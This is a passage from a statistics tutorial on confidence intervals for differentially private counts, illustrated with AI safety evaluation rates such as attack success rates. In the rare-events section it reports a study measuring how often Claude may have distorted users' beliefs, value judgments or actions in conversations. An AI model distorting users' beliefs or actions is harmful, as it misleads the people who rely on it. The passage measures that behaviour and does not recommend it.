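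Reducing the noise solved the problem. With Laplace noise at the same ε, the average widths fell to 0.344 by simulation and 0.339 by formula. With Gaussian noise but twice as many records, they were 0.699 and 0.669. Miao and Li recommend a larger sample or a larger privacy budget in such cases.

This danger is negligible for a log of 400 attempts, even at ε = 0.1. It is serious for a single category with 40 attempts, because at ε = 0.1 about 2.7% of redraws from a noisy total of 40 would give a total of zero or less. A simple check is to rerun the simulation with different random numbers and many more redraws. If the width varies widely between runs or keeps growing with more redraws, the denominator is too close to zero, and the formula's interval is not reliable either.

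### Redrawing the log as well

Miao and Li simulate only the privacy noise and use the textbook formula for the sampling error, whereas the parametric bootstrap simulates both. Ferrando, Wang and Sheldon (2020), in *Parametric Bootstrap for Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, recommend it as the default for small and medium datasets. "Parametric" means that the analyst assumes a type of distribution for the data and estimates its parameters from the release. For a safety rate, the obvious model is that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, so the only parameter is the rate.

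In the running example, the steps are:

1. Treat the published rate of 10.4% and the noisy total, rounded to 401, as if they were true.
2. Make up a log of 401 attempts, each with a 10.4% chance of success.
3. Add fresh noise to its success and failure counts exactly as the publisher did, and compute the rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

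One simulated log might have 36 successes and 365 failures. Adding noise of +0.5 to the successes and −1.1 to the failures gives a rate of 36.5/400.4, or 9.1%. Repeating this many times gives an interval of about 7.4% to 13.5%, the same as the formula gives.

Step 5 gives Efron's percentile interval. An alternative, the pivotal interval, uses the same simulated rates to estimate the error of the published rate and then subtracts that error. In the example, the simulated rates reach 3.1 points above 10.4%, so the pivotal interval reaches 3.1 points below it and runs from 7.3% to 13.4%. The percentile interval is preferable for a low rate because its upper side is longer, as it should be when successes are few.

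Rare redraws with a denominator near zero produce extreme rates, which can inflate a variance but have little effect on percentiles, because each redraw counts as only one value among thousands. Unlike a variance, percentiles also reflect the shape of the error, including the long tails of Laplace noise. With a public total, ε = 0.1 and a published rate of 10%, percentiles give the half-width of 7.9 points from the second section, while the formula gives 7.5.

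Percentiles require more redraws, because few simulated rates lie near the ends of the interval. With 200 redraws, each end of the interval in the running example has a standard error of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.04 points with 10,000. The extra redraws are no obstacle for a single rate, but they were a serious one for the census, because each run of the algorithm cost about $1,500 for the smaller set of tables and $10,000 for the larger. Ashmead and colleagues therefore also built intervals from the simulated standard deviation, which needs fewer runs.

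### How well the bootstrap works

Ferrando and colleagues tested the bootstrap on data simulated from several standard distributions, with 1,000 trials for each setting. Its intervals had close to nominal coverage even in very small samples. Intervals that relied on large-sample theory and ignored the privacy noise contained the true value too rarely until the samples were large. The bootstrap also worked for yes-or-no data under a different privacy method, which releases one random draw from a Bayesian estimate instead of adding noise to a count. For the mean of normal data, it gave narrower and better calibrated intervals than a method that splits the data into subsets, computes an estimate on each and adds noise to their average.

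These tests drew the data from the same type of distribution that the bootstrap assumed. Chadha, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2024), in *Resampling Methods for Private Statistical Inference*, point out that the method's guarantees depend on this match. Their own alternative assumes no particular distribution, but it has to use the private data again, so only the holder of the log can compute the interval. If the estimate and their bootstrap each use ε, the total privacy loss is 2ε.

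For a safety log, the risky assumption is that all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and drawing more bootstrap samples will not reveal whether it is wrong. In the second section's fixed list of prompts, few outcomes vary, so a bootstrap that gives every prompt a 10% chance of success produces a half-width of about 3.0 points when 1.3 would be enough. If a few people made most of the attempts, the interval would probably be too narrow instead.

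The bootstrap also fails when the published estimate is biased. This happens with measurements that have no natural limits. One person could change the total by any amount, so the publisher has to clamp the measurements, replacing values outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Wang, Chang and Awan (2025), in *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap*, simulated 100 values from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and clamped them to the range 0 to 3. They compared their own correction with several others, including the method from Awan and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based, Finite-sample Inference for Privatized Data*.

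| Method | Coverage for the mean | Coverage for the standard deviation | Average width for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile bootstrap | 69.7% | 0.6% | 0.311 |
| Bootstrap with the bias correction of Ferrando and colleagues | 80.8% | 37.1% | 0.311 |
| Bootstrap with the correction of Wang and colleagues | 95.9% | 95.1% | 0.463 |
| Method of Awan and Wang | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.599 |

The 0.6% comes from clamping the data twice. Clamping reduces their standard deviation from 1 to about 0.84. The bootstrap treats 0.84 as the true value, simulates data with that standard deviation and clamps them again, so its simulated estimates are centred even lower and almost never reach 1. Wang and colleagues instead search for the mean and standard deviation that, after clamping and noise, would on average give results like the published ones, and start the bootstrap from those values.

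A plain safety rate avoids this problem because each yes-or-no outcome is already 0 or 1 and needs no clamping. The problem would arise for an average harm score without an upper limit, or for the average number of attempts before a jailbreak works. Rates do have a related problem when the published success count is zero or negative, because there is then no valid success probability to simulate from. Setting the probability to zero produces simulated logs with no successes, so the interval reflects only the privacy noise.

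### When to use simulation

For one rate with unadjusted counts and plenty of attempts, the formula is a better choice than the simulation, which adds only random variation. The formula gives every reader the same answer, and anyone can check it by hand.

Simulation is more useful when the publisher adjusted the noisy counts. Suppose the publisher shifts two noisy counts so that they add up to a public total, as in the previous section. A reader using the formula has to notice that this changes the noise variance and derive the new value. With simulation, the reader repeats the adjustment in every redraw, so the publisher only has to disclose the adjustment rule, ideally as code.

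The same approach works when the publisher releases a noisy table or a synthetic log. Neunhoeffer, Sheldon and Smith (2023), in *Bootstrap-based, General-purpose Statistical Inference from Differential Private Releases*, draw new datasets from the released one and run the publisher's entire procedure on each. In one test, they used a table of three yes-or-no variables with eight noisy cells and replaced negative counts with zero. This replacement introduces bias, but with 1,000 records, their intervals for three regression coefficients still had close to 95% coverage at every privacy level they tried. Intervals that treated the noisy table as exact failed when the privacy protection was strong.

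Simulation also suits statistics that have no convenient slope for the delta method. Suppose an evaluator publishes noisy counts for five types of attack, and a reader wants an interval for the gap between the highest and lowest success rates. When the rates are close together, the highest and lowest types can change from one redraw to the next, so the delta method does not apply. The bootstrap can simulate the gap directly, but noise tends to widen the gap when the rates are similar. The reader should compare the average simulated gap with the gap in the starting rates. If the simulated gap is clearly larger, the published gap is probably too large as well, and the plain percentile interval will be centred too high.

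## Few attempts: exact and Bayesian intervals

Evaluators often want a rate for a single type of attack, which has far fewer records than the whole log. Suppose 4 of 40 attempts succeed, so the rate is still 10%, and the publisher releases noisy counts of successes and failures at ε = 0.5. If the noisy counts equal the true ones, the formula correction gives a sampling variance of 0.00225 and a noise variance of 0.0041. The 95% interval is 10% ± 15.6 points, or −5.6% to 25.6%.

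The interval's lower end is impossible, and its upper end is too low. The noisy total is not the main cause, because its noise has a standard deviation of 4, which is a tenth of 40 and only just within the rule of thumb for the delta method. Better methods calculate the interval from the full distribution of the noisy count instead of using the formula. They correct both ends, but they can't make the interval narrow.

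### Where the formula loses accuracy

The causes are easier to separate if the total of 40 is public and only the success count gets noise. The noise then has a standard deviation of 2.8 successes, and the formula's interval is −6.7% to 26.7%. At an underlying rate of 10%, the method's coverage, calculated from the binomial and Laplace distributions, is 93.8%, close to the nominal 95%. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 4.6% of releases and above it in 1.6%, so most misses make the model look safer than it is.

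Part of the shortfall comes from the shape of the error. Even if the reader knew the true variance, coverage would be 94.4%, with misses of 2.6% on the low side and 3.0% on the high side. This is 0.6 points below 95% because the interval uses 1.96, the multiplier for a normal distribution, when the error is mostly Laplace noise.

The rest comes from estimating the variance from a noisy count. If the publisher releases 1 success instead of 4, the estimated sampling variance is 0.0006 instead of 0.00225, and the half-width shrinks to 14.7 points. If the publisher releases 7, it grows to 18.2 points. The interval is shortest when its centre is too low, which produces the lopsided misses.

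Because the interval is symmetric, it also extends below zero in about 86% of releases in this example. Clipping it at zero doesn't reduce coverage, because the underlying rate can't be negative, but it doesn't improve the upper end.

Published simulations show the same weakness at low rates. Shoham and Ligett tested noise-corrected intervals for the ratio of two groups' rates, with 200 records in each group. In a conservative version with Gaussian noise, coverage was 91.1% to 92.0% when one specific group had a rate of 10%, and 93.6% to 95.7% when that group's rate was higher.

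### A range from 77% to 100%

Asiaee and Pal report the widest range of results for corrected intervals. They built intervals for three statistical models, each at two sample sizes and several values of ε, with 1,000 runs per setting. Coverage ranged from 76.8% to 100% with the formula correction, and from 94.1% to 96.1% without privacy noise.

The low end comes from a Poisson regression, which models how a count depends on other measurements, rather than from a success rate. It used 500 records at ε = 0.1. Asiaee and Pal give two reasons for the low figure. First, one record could move the released average by up to 0.24, 120 times as much as one record can move a rate over 500 attempts, so the privacy noise was very large. Second, the variance formula divides by a measure of how informative the data are, and in this model that measure depends exponentially on the noisy estimate. Errors of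 +1 and −1 in an exponent multiply a quantity by 2.72 and 0.37, which average 1.54 instead of 1. The noise therefore makes the data look more informative than they are, and the interval is too narrow.

This is a more severe form of the estimated-variance problem. For a plain rate with a public total N, the noise term 2/(ε²N²) does not depend on the released count, so only the sampling term can be wrong. The log-odds interval's noise term for the successes, 2/(ε²S²), depends on the published count S, so the ordinary scale is safer when there are few successes. At ε = 0.5, for example, this term is 0.5 when S is 4 but only 0.08 when noise has raised S to 10.

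Coverage near 100% is not a success either, because the intervals can be very wide. In a test on census data with 500 records and ε = 0.5, the corrected intervals for a logistic regression covered the true values nearly every time. The longest interval across all settings of that test spanned 91 units of log odds, while the distance between probabilities of 1% and 99% is about 9 units. In the simplest model, the mean of 1,000 normally distributed values, coverage was between 94.7% and 95.5% at every ε.

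### Using the candidate's own variance

A small change to the formula removes much of the bias. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for rates without privacy noise, takes each candidate rate p in turn and asks whether the published rate r is within 1.96 standard deviations of it. The standard deviation is the one that p itself would produce. Kao and Reiter extend this to a noisy rate by keeping every p for which

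(r − p)² ≤ 1.96² · (p(1 − p)/N + 2/(ε²N²)).

With 4 published successes out of a public 40 at ε = 0.5, this gives −2.8% to 29.8%. The upper end has risen by 3 points because counts would vary more at a true rate of 30% than at 10%. The lower end is still negative, and the method still treats the error as bell-shaped, which Kao and Reiter point out is incorrect.

### Testing every candidate rate

The exact interval extends the Clopper-Pearson interval, the classical exact method for yes-or-no data, by including the privacy noise in the test. It does not use a normal approximation. In Kao and Reiter's version, the reader computes the interval as follows.

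1. List candidate rates from 0 to 1 in small steps, for example 1,000 of them.
2. For each candidate p, simulate 5,000 logs of N attempts with success probability p, and add fresh noise to each success count.
3. Find the share of simulated noisy counts at or above the published one, and the share at or below it.
4. Keep p if both shares exceed 2.5%. The interval runs from the lowest candidate kept to the highest.

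Readers who write their own code should follow the rule in step 4, because the paper's formulas print the inequality the other way round.

For one count, a sum can replace the simulation. The probability that the noisy count is at most s is

Σₓ Pr(x successes in N attempts at rate p) · Pr(noise ≤ s − x),

where x runs from 0 to N. In the example, a published count of 4 or less has a probability of 51% if the true rate is 10%, 13% if it is 20%, and 1% if it is 35%. It falls to 2.5% at a rate of 29.8%, which is the upper end of the interval. At the other end, even a model that never gave in would produce a published count of 4 or more in 6.8% of releases, from noise alone. No low rate can be ruled out, so the interval is 0% to 29.8%.

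Because Laplace noise is continuous, the test can reject exactly 2.5% of releases on each side. The exact interval therefore has 95% coverage at every underlying rate between 0 and 1, however small the log. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval usually has more than 95% coverage, because counts are whole numbers and its test usually has to reject less than 2.5% on each side.

Kao and Reiter assume that the total number of attempts is public. When the failures carry noise too, the reader can test each candidate rate p with S − p(S + F), where S and F are the noisy successes and failures. This quantity averages zero if p is the true rate. If the reader takes the noisy total of 40 as the number of attempts, the interval for the opening example is about 0% to 27%, compared with −5.6% to 25.6% from the formula. Its coverage is only approximately 95% because the true number of attempts is unknown.

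### Averaging over the possible true counts

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each rate was before anyone saw the data. It then updates that distribution with the release. The reader doesn't know the true count x behind the published count s, so the calculation sums over every possibility:

plausibility of p ∝ prior(p) · Σₓ e^(−ε|s − x|) · C(N, x) · pˣ(1 − p)^(N − x).

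The exponential is proportional to the probability density of the Laplace noise that would turn x into s. The remaining factors are the binomial probability of x successes at rate p, where C(N, x) is the number of ways to choose which x attempts succeed. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the exponential becomes e^(−(s − x)²/(2σ²)).

A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which makes every true count from 0 to 40 equally likely before the release. After the release, each count's weight therefore depends only on the noise. For a published count of 4 at ε = 0.5, the weights are as follows.

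| True count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 15.7% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 5.4% |

The reader picks a true count x at random with these weights, then draws a rate from the distribution that would apply if x were the exact number of successes in 40 attempts, which is Beta(x + 1, 41 − x). The reader repeats this several thousand times and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the rates. The remaining rates span the 95% interval, which here is 1.4% to 30.6%.

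The methods compare as follows for 4 published successes out of a public 40.

| Method | 95% interval at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Formula correction | −6.7% to 26.7% |
| Wilson with noise | −2.8% to 29.8% |
| Exact | 0% to 29.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.4% to 30.6% |

The three alternatives agree to within a point on the upper end, which for an attack success rate is usually the end that matters.

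### Kao and Reiter's comparison

Kao and Reiter tested all of these intervals on logs of 100 and 1,000 records, with underlying rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. They used Laplace noise with an ε of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 5, and ran each setting 5,000 times. They tried both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. The table shows coverage and average length, in percentage points, for 100 records.

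| ε | Rate | Formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform | Bayesian, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 95.9%, 57 | 95.5%, 56 | 97.6%, 56 | 95.5%, 44 | 98.1%, 40 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 94.8%, 57 | 94.6%, 56 | 97.5%, 55 | 97.0%, 48 | 97.9%, 49 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 93.5%, 59 | 93.9%, 57 | 96.0%, 61 | 95.2%, 56 | 93.8%, 65 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 97.3%, 57 | 97.2%, 56 | 97.3%, 55 | 96.6%, 48 | 98.1%, 49 |
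| 0.3 | 10% | 93.7%, 22 | 97.2%, 22 | 97.2%, 24 | 97.0%, 20 | 95.7%, 20 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 93.9%, 24 | 94.4%, 24 | 95.3%, 24 | 95.4%, 24 | 94.5%, 25 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 94.4%, 27 | 94.8%, 26 | 95.1%, 27 | 94.8%, 27 | 95.0%, 27 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 93.8%, 24 | 94.6%, 24 | 95.4%, 25 | 94.9%, 24 | 94.0%, 25 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 93.5%, 16 | 95.0%, 16 | 95.8%, 17 | 95.2%, 16 | 93.2%, 16 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 94.1%, 19 | 94.5%, 19 | 95.6%, 19 | 95.0%, 19 | 94.7%, 19 |
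| 0.5 | 50% | 94.3%, 22 | 94.6%, 22 | 94.9%, 22 | 95.5%, 22 | 95.0%, 22 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 94.3%, 19 | 95.2%, 19 | 95.5%, 19 | 95.0%, 19 | 95.2%, 19 |
| 5 | 10% | 92.9%, 12 | 94.7%, 12 | 95.3%, 12 | 94.3%, 12 | 95.4%, 12 |
| 5 | 20% | 94.0%, 16 | 94.8%, 16 | 95.0%, 16 | 94.6%, 15 | 95.0%, 15 |
| 5 | 50% | 94.4%, 20 | 94.7%, 19 | 95.0%, 19 | 94.6%, 19 | 94.9%, 19 |
| 5 | 80% | 93.5%, 16 | 94.7%, 16 | 95.2%, 16 | 95.0%, 15 | 94.5%, 15 |

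Coverage is close to 95% almost everywhere, even for the plain formula. At a rate of 10%, the formula does worst when there is hardly any privacy noise, with 92.9% coverage at ε = 5. This shortfall comes from the textbook interval itself. As the noise grows, its known variance makes up more of the total variance, so the poorly estimated sampling variance matters less.

At ε = 0.1, the intervals are more than 40 points long, too wide to distinguish a model that resists nearly every attack from one that fails against a third of them. When the rate is 10%, the formula gives intervals that extend below 0 or above 1 in 90% of cases at ε = 0.1, 60% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 1% at 5. (The paper's text gives 16% for ε = 0.5, but a direct calculation agrees with the 27% in its table.) With 1,000 records, the exact and Bayesian intervals cover the true rate between 94.2% and 95.6% of the time in every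 setting, and they are at most 8 points long.

Kao and Reiter recommend the Bayesian intervals, mainly because they are shorter than the exact ones at ε = 0.1 with 100 records. This advantage is probably much smaller than it appears in the table. The formula's length of 57 percentage points matches the width before clipping, so it includes impossible rates. For a published rate of 10% in this setting, the clipped formula interval is 0% to 38%, the exact interval calculated from the sum is 0% to 41%, and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is 1% to 43%. The exact interval's reported coverage of 97.6% is also about eight standard errors above the 95% it should have with continuous noise. The simulated version apparently kept more candidates than the test requires.

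Small differences in coverage also deserve caution. The formula interval should have the same coverage at rates of 20% and 80%, because the two cases are symmetric. But at ε = 0.1 its coverage was 94.8% at one and 97.3% at the other, a gap too large to be due to chance with 5,000 runs.

None of these methods helps when the noise is much larger than the count. With a published count of 4 successes, a public total of 40 attempts, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives an interval of −60% to 80%, and the exact interval is 0% to 86%.

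### The best noise and the best test

Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, show that different noise or a better test can do little to shorten the interval. They find the most powerful private test of a claim such as "the attack success rate is at most 5%", meaning the test most likely to reject the claim when it is false. The comparison covers every possible private test, including those that never publish a count.

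The outcome of a private test must be partly random, because one person's record must not determine it. When the true count goes up by one, differential privacy lets the probability of rejecting grow by a factor of at most e^ε, and the probability of not rejecting shrink by at most the same factor. At ε = 1, if a test rejects with probability 1% at some count, its rejection probabilities at the next six counts can be at most 2.7%, 7.4%, 20%, 55%, 83% and 94%. A higher count is always stronger evidence that the rate exceeds 5%, so the best test raises the probability of rejecting as fast as these limits allow.

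This fastest climb has the same shape as the cumulative distribution of a kind of noise that Awan and Slavković call Tulap, short for truncated uniform Laplace. When δ = 0, Tulap noise is discrete Laplace noise plus a random fraction between −½ and ½. A publisher can therefore add one draw of Tulap noise to the success count, and readers can use the published number to run the most powerful test of any rate they choose. The random fraction makes the published count continuous, so the test can have an error rate of exactly 5%. For δ above zero, the publisher cuts off the tails of the distribution.

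Readers calculate the p-value with the sum for the exact interval, using the Tulap distribution for the noise. The rates that the test doesn't reject form a one-sided interval, such as "at most 25%". No other method with the same privacy guarantee and coverage is less likely to include a rate that is too high. The gain over ordinary Laplace noise is small, since the Tulap variance is 1.92 instead of 2 at ε = 1, and 7.92 instead of 8 at ε = 0.5.

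For two-sided intervals, no single test is best against both higher and lower rates. Awan and Slavković compare two practical versions. The first combines two one-sided tests at 2.5% each, like the exact interval above. The second rejects a candidate rate when the published count is too far from its expected value in either direction. With 30 records at ε = 1, coverage averaged 94.96% over the range of rates. The second version's intervals were about 2% shorter at a rate of 50% but about 4% longer near 0 or 1, so the pair of one-sided tests suits low attack success rates better. In a separate experiment of the same size, a test based on a normal approximation rejected true claims too often at low rates.

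### Simulation with a guarantee

The exact sum requires a tractable distribution for the published number. Simulation can replace the sum, but ordinary simulation adds its own error, since 5,000 draws only estimate a 2.5% tail. Awan and Wang found a way to guarantee coverage despite this error, even with a few hundred draws, and their method can be applied to a success count.

1. Generate 200 sets of random numbers. Each set contains one number between 0 and 1 for every attempt, and one draw of privacy noise.
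2. For a candidate rate p, turn each set into a simulated release. An attempt succeeds if its number is at most p, and the noise is added to the count of successes.
3. Put the real published count among the 200 simulated ones and find its rank.
4. Keep p if the rank is between 5 and 195 out of 201. Repeat with other candidates, using the same random numbers.

If p is the true rate, the real count comes from the same process as the 200 simulated ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The probability that it falls among the 191 accepted ranks is therefore 191/201, or 95.02%. This result is exact for 200 draws. More draws make the interval more stable but aren't needed for its coverage.

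Awan and Wang tested a version of the method on 100 yes-or-no records with a rate of 20% and Tulap noise at ε = 1. Its intervals covered the true rate 94.9% of the time and had an average length of 16.6 percentage points. The interval that Awan and Slavković calculate from the exact distribution had 94.7% coverage and a length of 16.3 points, so the guarantee made the interval about 1.5% longer.

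For a single count with a public total, the exact sum is simpler and gives a slightly shorter interval. The simulation is more useful when the publisher has clamped or otherwise transformed the data. It can also handle a private total by treating the number of attempts as a second unknown. The reader then keeps a rate if any plausible number of attempts makes the release unsurprising. This tends to make the interval too conservative. In a regression test with several unknowns, the method rejected true claims at most 0.4% of the time, although it was allowed to reject them 5% of the time.

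### Calling a Bayesian interval a confidence interval

Given the prior and the published count, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true rate with 95% probability. This differs from the coverage defined earlier, which requires a method's intervals to contain the true rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Bayesian intervals have 95% coverage only on average over rates drawn from the prior, so coverage at a particular rate can be higher or lower.

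In Kao and Reiter's simulations, the distinction hardly mattered. With 100 records, coverage was between 94.3% and 97.0% for the uniform prior, and between 93.2% and 98.1% for the Jeffreys prior. But the lowest rate they tried was 10%, and safety rates are often lower. With 40 attempts at ε = 0.5 and a uniform prior, the lower end of the interval never falls below 0.16%, whatever count the publisher releases. If the true rate is 0.1%, coverage is therefore zero. This happens because the interval always excludes the lowest 2.5% of the plausible rates. A one-sided interval that starts at zero avoids this.

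Informative priors carry a larger risk. *Bayesian Inference on Ratios Subject to Differentially Private Noise* (Li, 2021) tested intervals for the ratio of an exact count of 300 to a noisy count of 30,000 at ε = 0.05. Coverage was 94.7% with a uniform prior on the larger count, from 25,000 to 35,000, and 95.1% with a confident prior centred on the truth. It fell to 61.8% when the same kind of prior was centred on 31,000, about seven of its own standard deviations from the truth. The bad prior did no visible harm once the smaller count's sampling error was much larger than the privacy noise.

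A developer might use such a prior, for instance by assuming that a new model resists attacks as well as the previous one did. With 40 attempts and strong noise, that assumption could largely determine the interval, and the release would then provide little information about the new model.

An evaluator can reasonably call a Bayesian interval a "95% confidence interval" after checking its coverage by simulation, using the actual log size and ε and the whole range of rates that might apply. The check needs no private data. Without it, the accurate name is "95% credible interval", with the prior stated next to it. If the evaluator also publishes the unadjusted noisy counts, readers who reject the prior can calculate an exact interval.

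## Rare events, zero counts and clipped releases

The most serious harms are usually the rarest, so their rates are often estimated from only a few events. For example, a log of a million conversations with 1,500 harmful ones and a log of 2,000 conversations with 2 harmful ones have similar rates of harm, 0.15% and 0.1%. But at ε = 1, the privacy noise is negligible in the large log and as big as the sampling error in the small one.

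### The number of events decides

Let λ be the expected number of events. For a rare event, the sampling variance Np(1 − p) is close to λ, so the inflation factor simplifies to

R ≈ √(1 + 2/(ε²λ)),

and the number of records drops out. At ε = 1, R is 1.0007 for 1,500 events and 1.41 for 2 events. It would also be 1.41 for 2 events in a million conversations. A larger log helps only because it usually contains more events.

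For a rare harm, most readers want an upper limit on its rate. The noise raises this limit less than R suggests. With an exact count of 2, the 95% upper limit is 6.3 expected events, or 0.31% of 2,000 conversations. If the publisher adds noise at ε = 1 and the released count is also 2, the limit is 6.5 events, or 0.33%. The difference is small because a log with 6 expected events would have a sampling variance of 6, three times that of the noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise variance is much larger than the sampling variance, and a released count of 2 gives a limit of 26 events, or 1.3%.

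### Noise on two published figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so these are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

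Each user adds at most 1 to either count. If OpenAI had counted every user and added Laplace noise at ε = 1, the noise would have had a standard deviation of 1.4 people. Even at ε = 0.001, the standard deviation would have been about 1,400 people, or less than 0.0002% of users, and both percentages would have stayed the same to two decimals. A service with 10,000 weekly users and the same 0.07% rate would expect 7 cases, and its R would be 1.13 at ε = 1 and 5.4 at ε = 0.1.

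At ChatGPT's scale, the classifier is a much larger source of error. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can substantially change the figures for such rare events, and that even an accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the false-positive rate rose by 0.01 percentage points, the count would grow by about 80,000 people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for signs that it had. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Signs that a user had taken a distorted action were rarer, appearing in 0.018%, or about 270, with a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.021%. The classifiers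 found no conversation in which a user had made a distorted value judgment.

Suppose the privacy unit is one conversation. Noise at ε = 1 would widen the interval for the 270 cases by 0.4%, too little to show at the published precision. At ε = 0.1 it would widen the interval by about a third, even though the log holds 1.5 million records.

A count of zero would need noise too. If a publisher released an exact zero, anyone who knew that a certain conversation was in the log would learn that the classifiers did not flag it. The publisher also could not add noise only to the nonzero counts, because any nonzero number would then reveal that at least one event occurred.

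### The rule of three with privacy noise

When an exact count is zero, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of records. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Counts of rare independent events follow the Poisson distribution, so a log with λ expected events has none with probability e^(−λ). This probability falls to 5% at λ = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If none of 400 attempts succeeds, the limit is 0.75%.

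Under differential privacy, the same question applies to the noisy count. Let y be the released count, with y ≤ 0, and let x be the true count. The release is y or lower when the Laplace noise is at most y − x, which has probability ½e^(ε(y − x)). Each additional event therefore multiplies the probability of such a low release by e^(−ε), whereas without noise a single event would make a count of zero impossible.

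The true count is unknown, so the next step is to average e^(−εx) over the Poisson distribution. The average is e^(−λ(1 − e^(−ε))), which gives

Pr(release ≤ y) = ½ · e^(εy) · e^(−λ(1 − e^(−ε))).

Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives the upper limit on the expected number of events:

λ = (ln 10 + εy)/(1 − e^(−ε)).

Dividing it by the number of attempts gives a rate. For a positive release, the exact method from the previous section applies, with all of the 5% error probability on one side.

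| ε | Limit at y = 0 | As a rate in 400 attempts | Interval is empty if y is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 3.0 events | 0.75% | never |
| 1 | 3.6 events | 0.9% | −2.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 events | 1.5% | −4.6 |
| 0.1 | 24 events | 6.0% | −23 |

At ε = 1, the noise therefore makes little difference when the release is zero, and the rule of three becomes a rule of 3.6. At ε = 0.1, a developer needs eight times as many attempts as with an exact zero to support the same claim. When ε is above about 1.5, the limit at y = 0 is below 3, because a log with no events produces a release of zero or less only half the time.

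For the harm that Sharma and colleagues looked for but did not detect, the ordinary rule gives an upper limit of 2 conversations per million. If a noisy count were released as zero, the limit would be 2.4 per million at ε = 1 and 16 per million at ε = 0.1. These limits apply only to conversations that the classifiers would flag. The initial screening step alone missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

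### When the interval is empty

The formula gives strange results for negative releases. Suppose all 400 attempts failed and the noise at ε = 1 is −0.8. The limit is then 2.4 events, or 0.6%, which is tighter than the 0.75% limit from the exact data. If the noise is −3, the limit is negative, so no possible rate passes the test and the interval is empty.

Empty intervals are consistent with 95% coverage. If the true rate is zero, any upper limit of zero or more is correct, so the method misses only when the interval is empty. This happens when the noise falls below −2.3/ε, which has probability ½e^(−2.3), or 5%, the full miss rate that 95% coverage allows. If the true rate is higher, empty intervals are less common and make up only part of the 5%. At ε = 1 with one expected event, they occur in 2.7% of releases.

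Particle physicists know this problem well because they look for rare signals among random background events. In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins give the example of an experiment that expects three background events and observes none. The standard method for setting an upper limit on the signal then gives an empty interval. The experimenters know that this interval can't contain the true value. Publishing it keeps the method's coverage correct, but Feldman and Cousins call this "not very comforting".

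Drawing new noise when the first draw gives an impossible answer, such as a negative count, breaks the privacy guarantee. Redrawing uses the true count again, and the chance of needing a redraw depends on that count, so it does not qualify as post-processing. McGlinchey and Mason (2021), in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy*, prove a guarantee of 2ε rather than ε for noise redrawn until the result is non-negative. For a single count with noise meant for ε = 1, the actual privacy loss is about 1.5. *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2018) likewise finds that confining the noise to the valid range almost always requires more noise for the same protection.

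A better solution is to treat every negative release as zero when computing the upper limit. At ε = 1, the limit is then never below 3.6 events, so coverage is still 95% for λ above 3.6 and rises to 100% for λ below it. With Laplace noise, this rule discards no evidence. The density of a release y ≤ 0 is proportional to e^(εy) · e^(−εx), and the factor containing y is the same for every true count x. A release of −3 is therefore no stronger evidence of a low count than a release of 0, and the tighter limit at −0.8 was an artefact of the test. With Gaussian noise, the rule does discard evidence, because a more negative release is stronger evidence of a low count.

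*CLs, PCL, etc* (Cowan, 2025) describes two other remedies used in physics. The CLs method takes the probability of a result at least this low at a candidate rate and divides it by the same probability with no signal. Here the factor ½e^(εy) cancels, and the limit is 3.0/(1 − e^(−ε)) for every y ≤ 0, or 4.7 events at ε = 1. A Bayesian calculation that treats all values of λ as equally plausible gives the same number. The method of Feldman and Cousins ranks possible results by their likelihood at a candidate rate relative to their likelihood at the best-fitting possible rate, and its intervals are never empty. *Enhancing the physical significance of Frequentist confidence intervals* reports the objection that its limits are too strict when an experiment records fewer events than the expected background. The objection is weak with Laplace noise, because all releases at or below zero have the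 same ranking and therefore the same limit.

The publisher also has to choose the type of interval before seeing the release. Feldman and Cousins consider a physicist who reports an upper limit if the result is small and a two-sided interval if it is large. For some true values, the resulting "90%" intervals have only 85% coverage. Similarly, a publisher who switches between 95% limits and 95% two-sided intervals can get 92.5% coverage, because a 5% risk of missing on one side combines with a 2.5% risk on the other. A publisher who expects to need two-sided intervals should use them throughout. At ε = 1, this raises the upper end for a release of zero from 3.6 events to 4.7.

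### What clipping does to small rates

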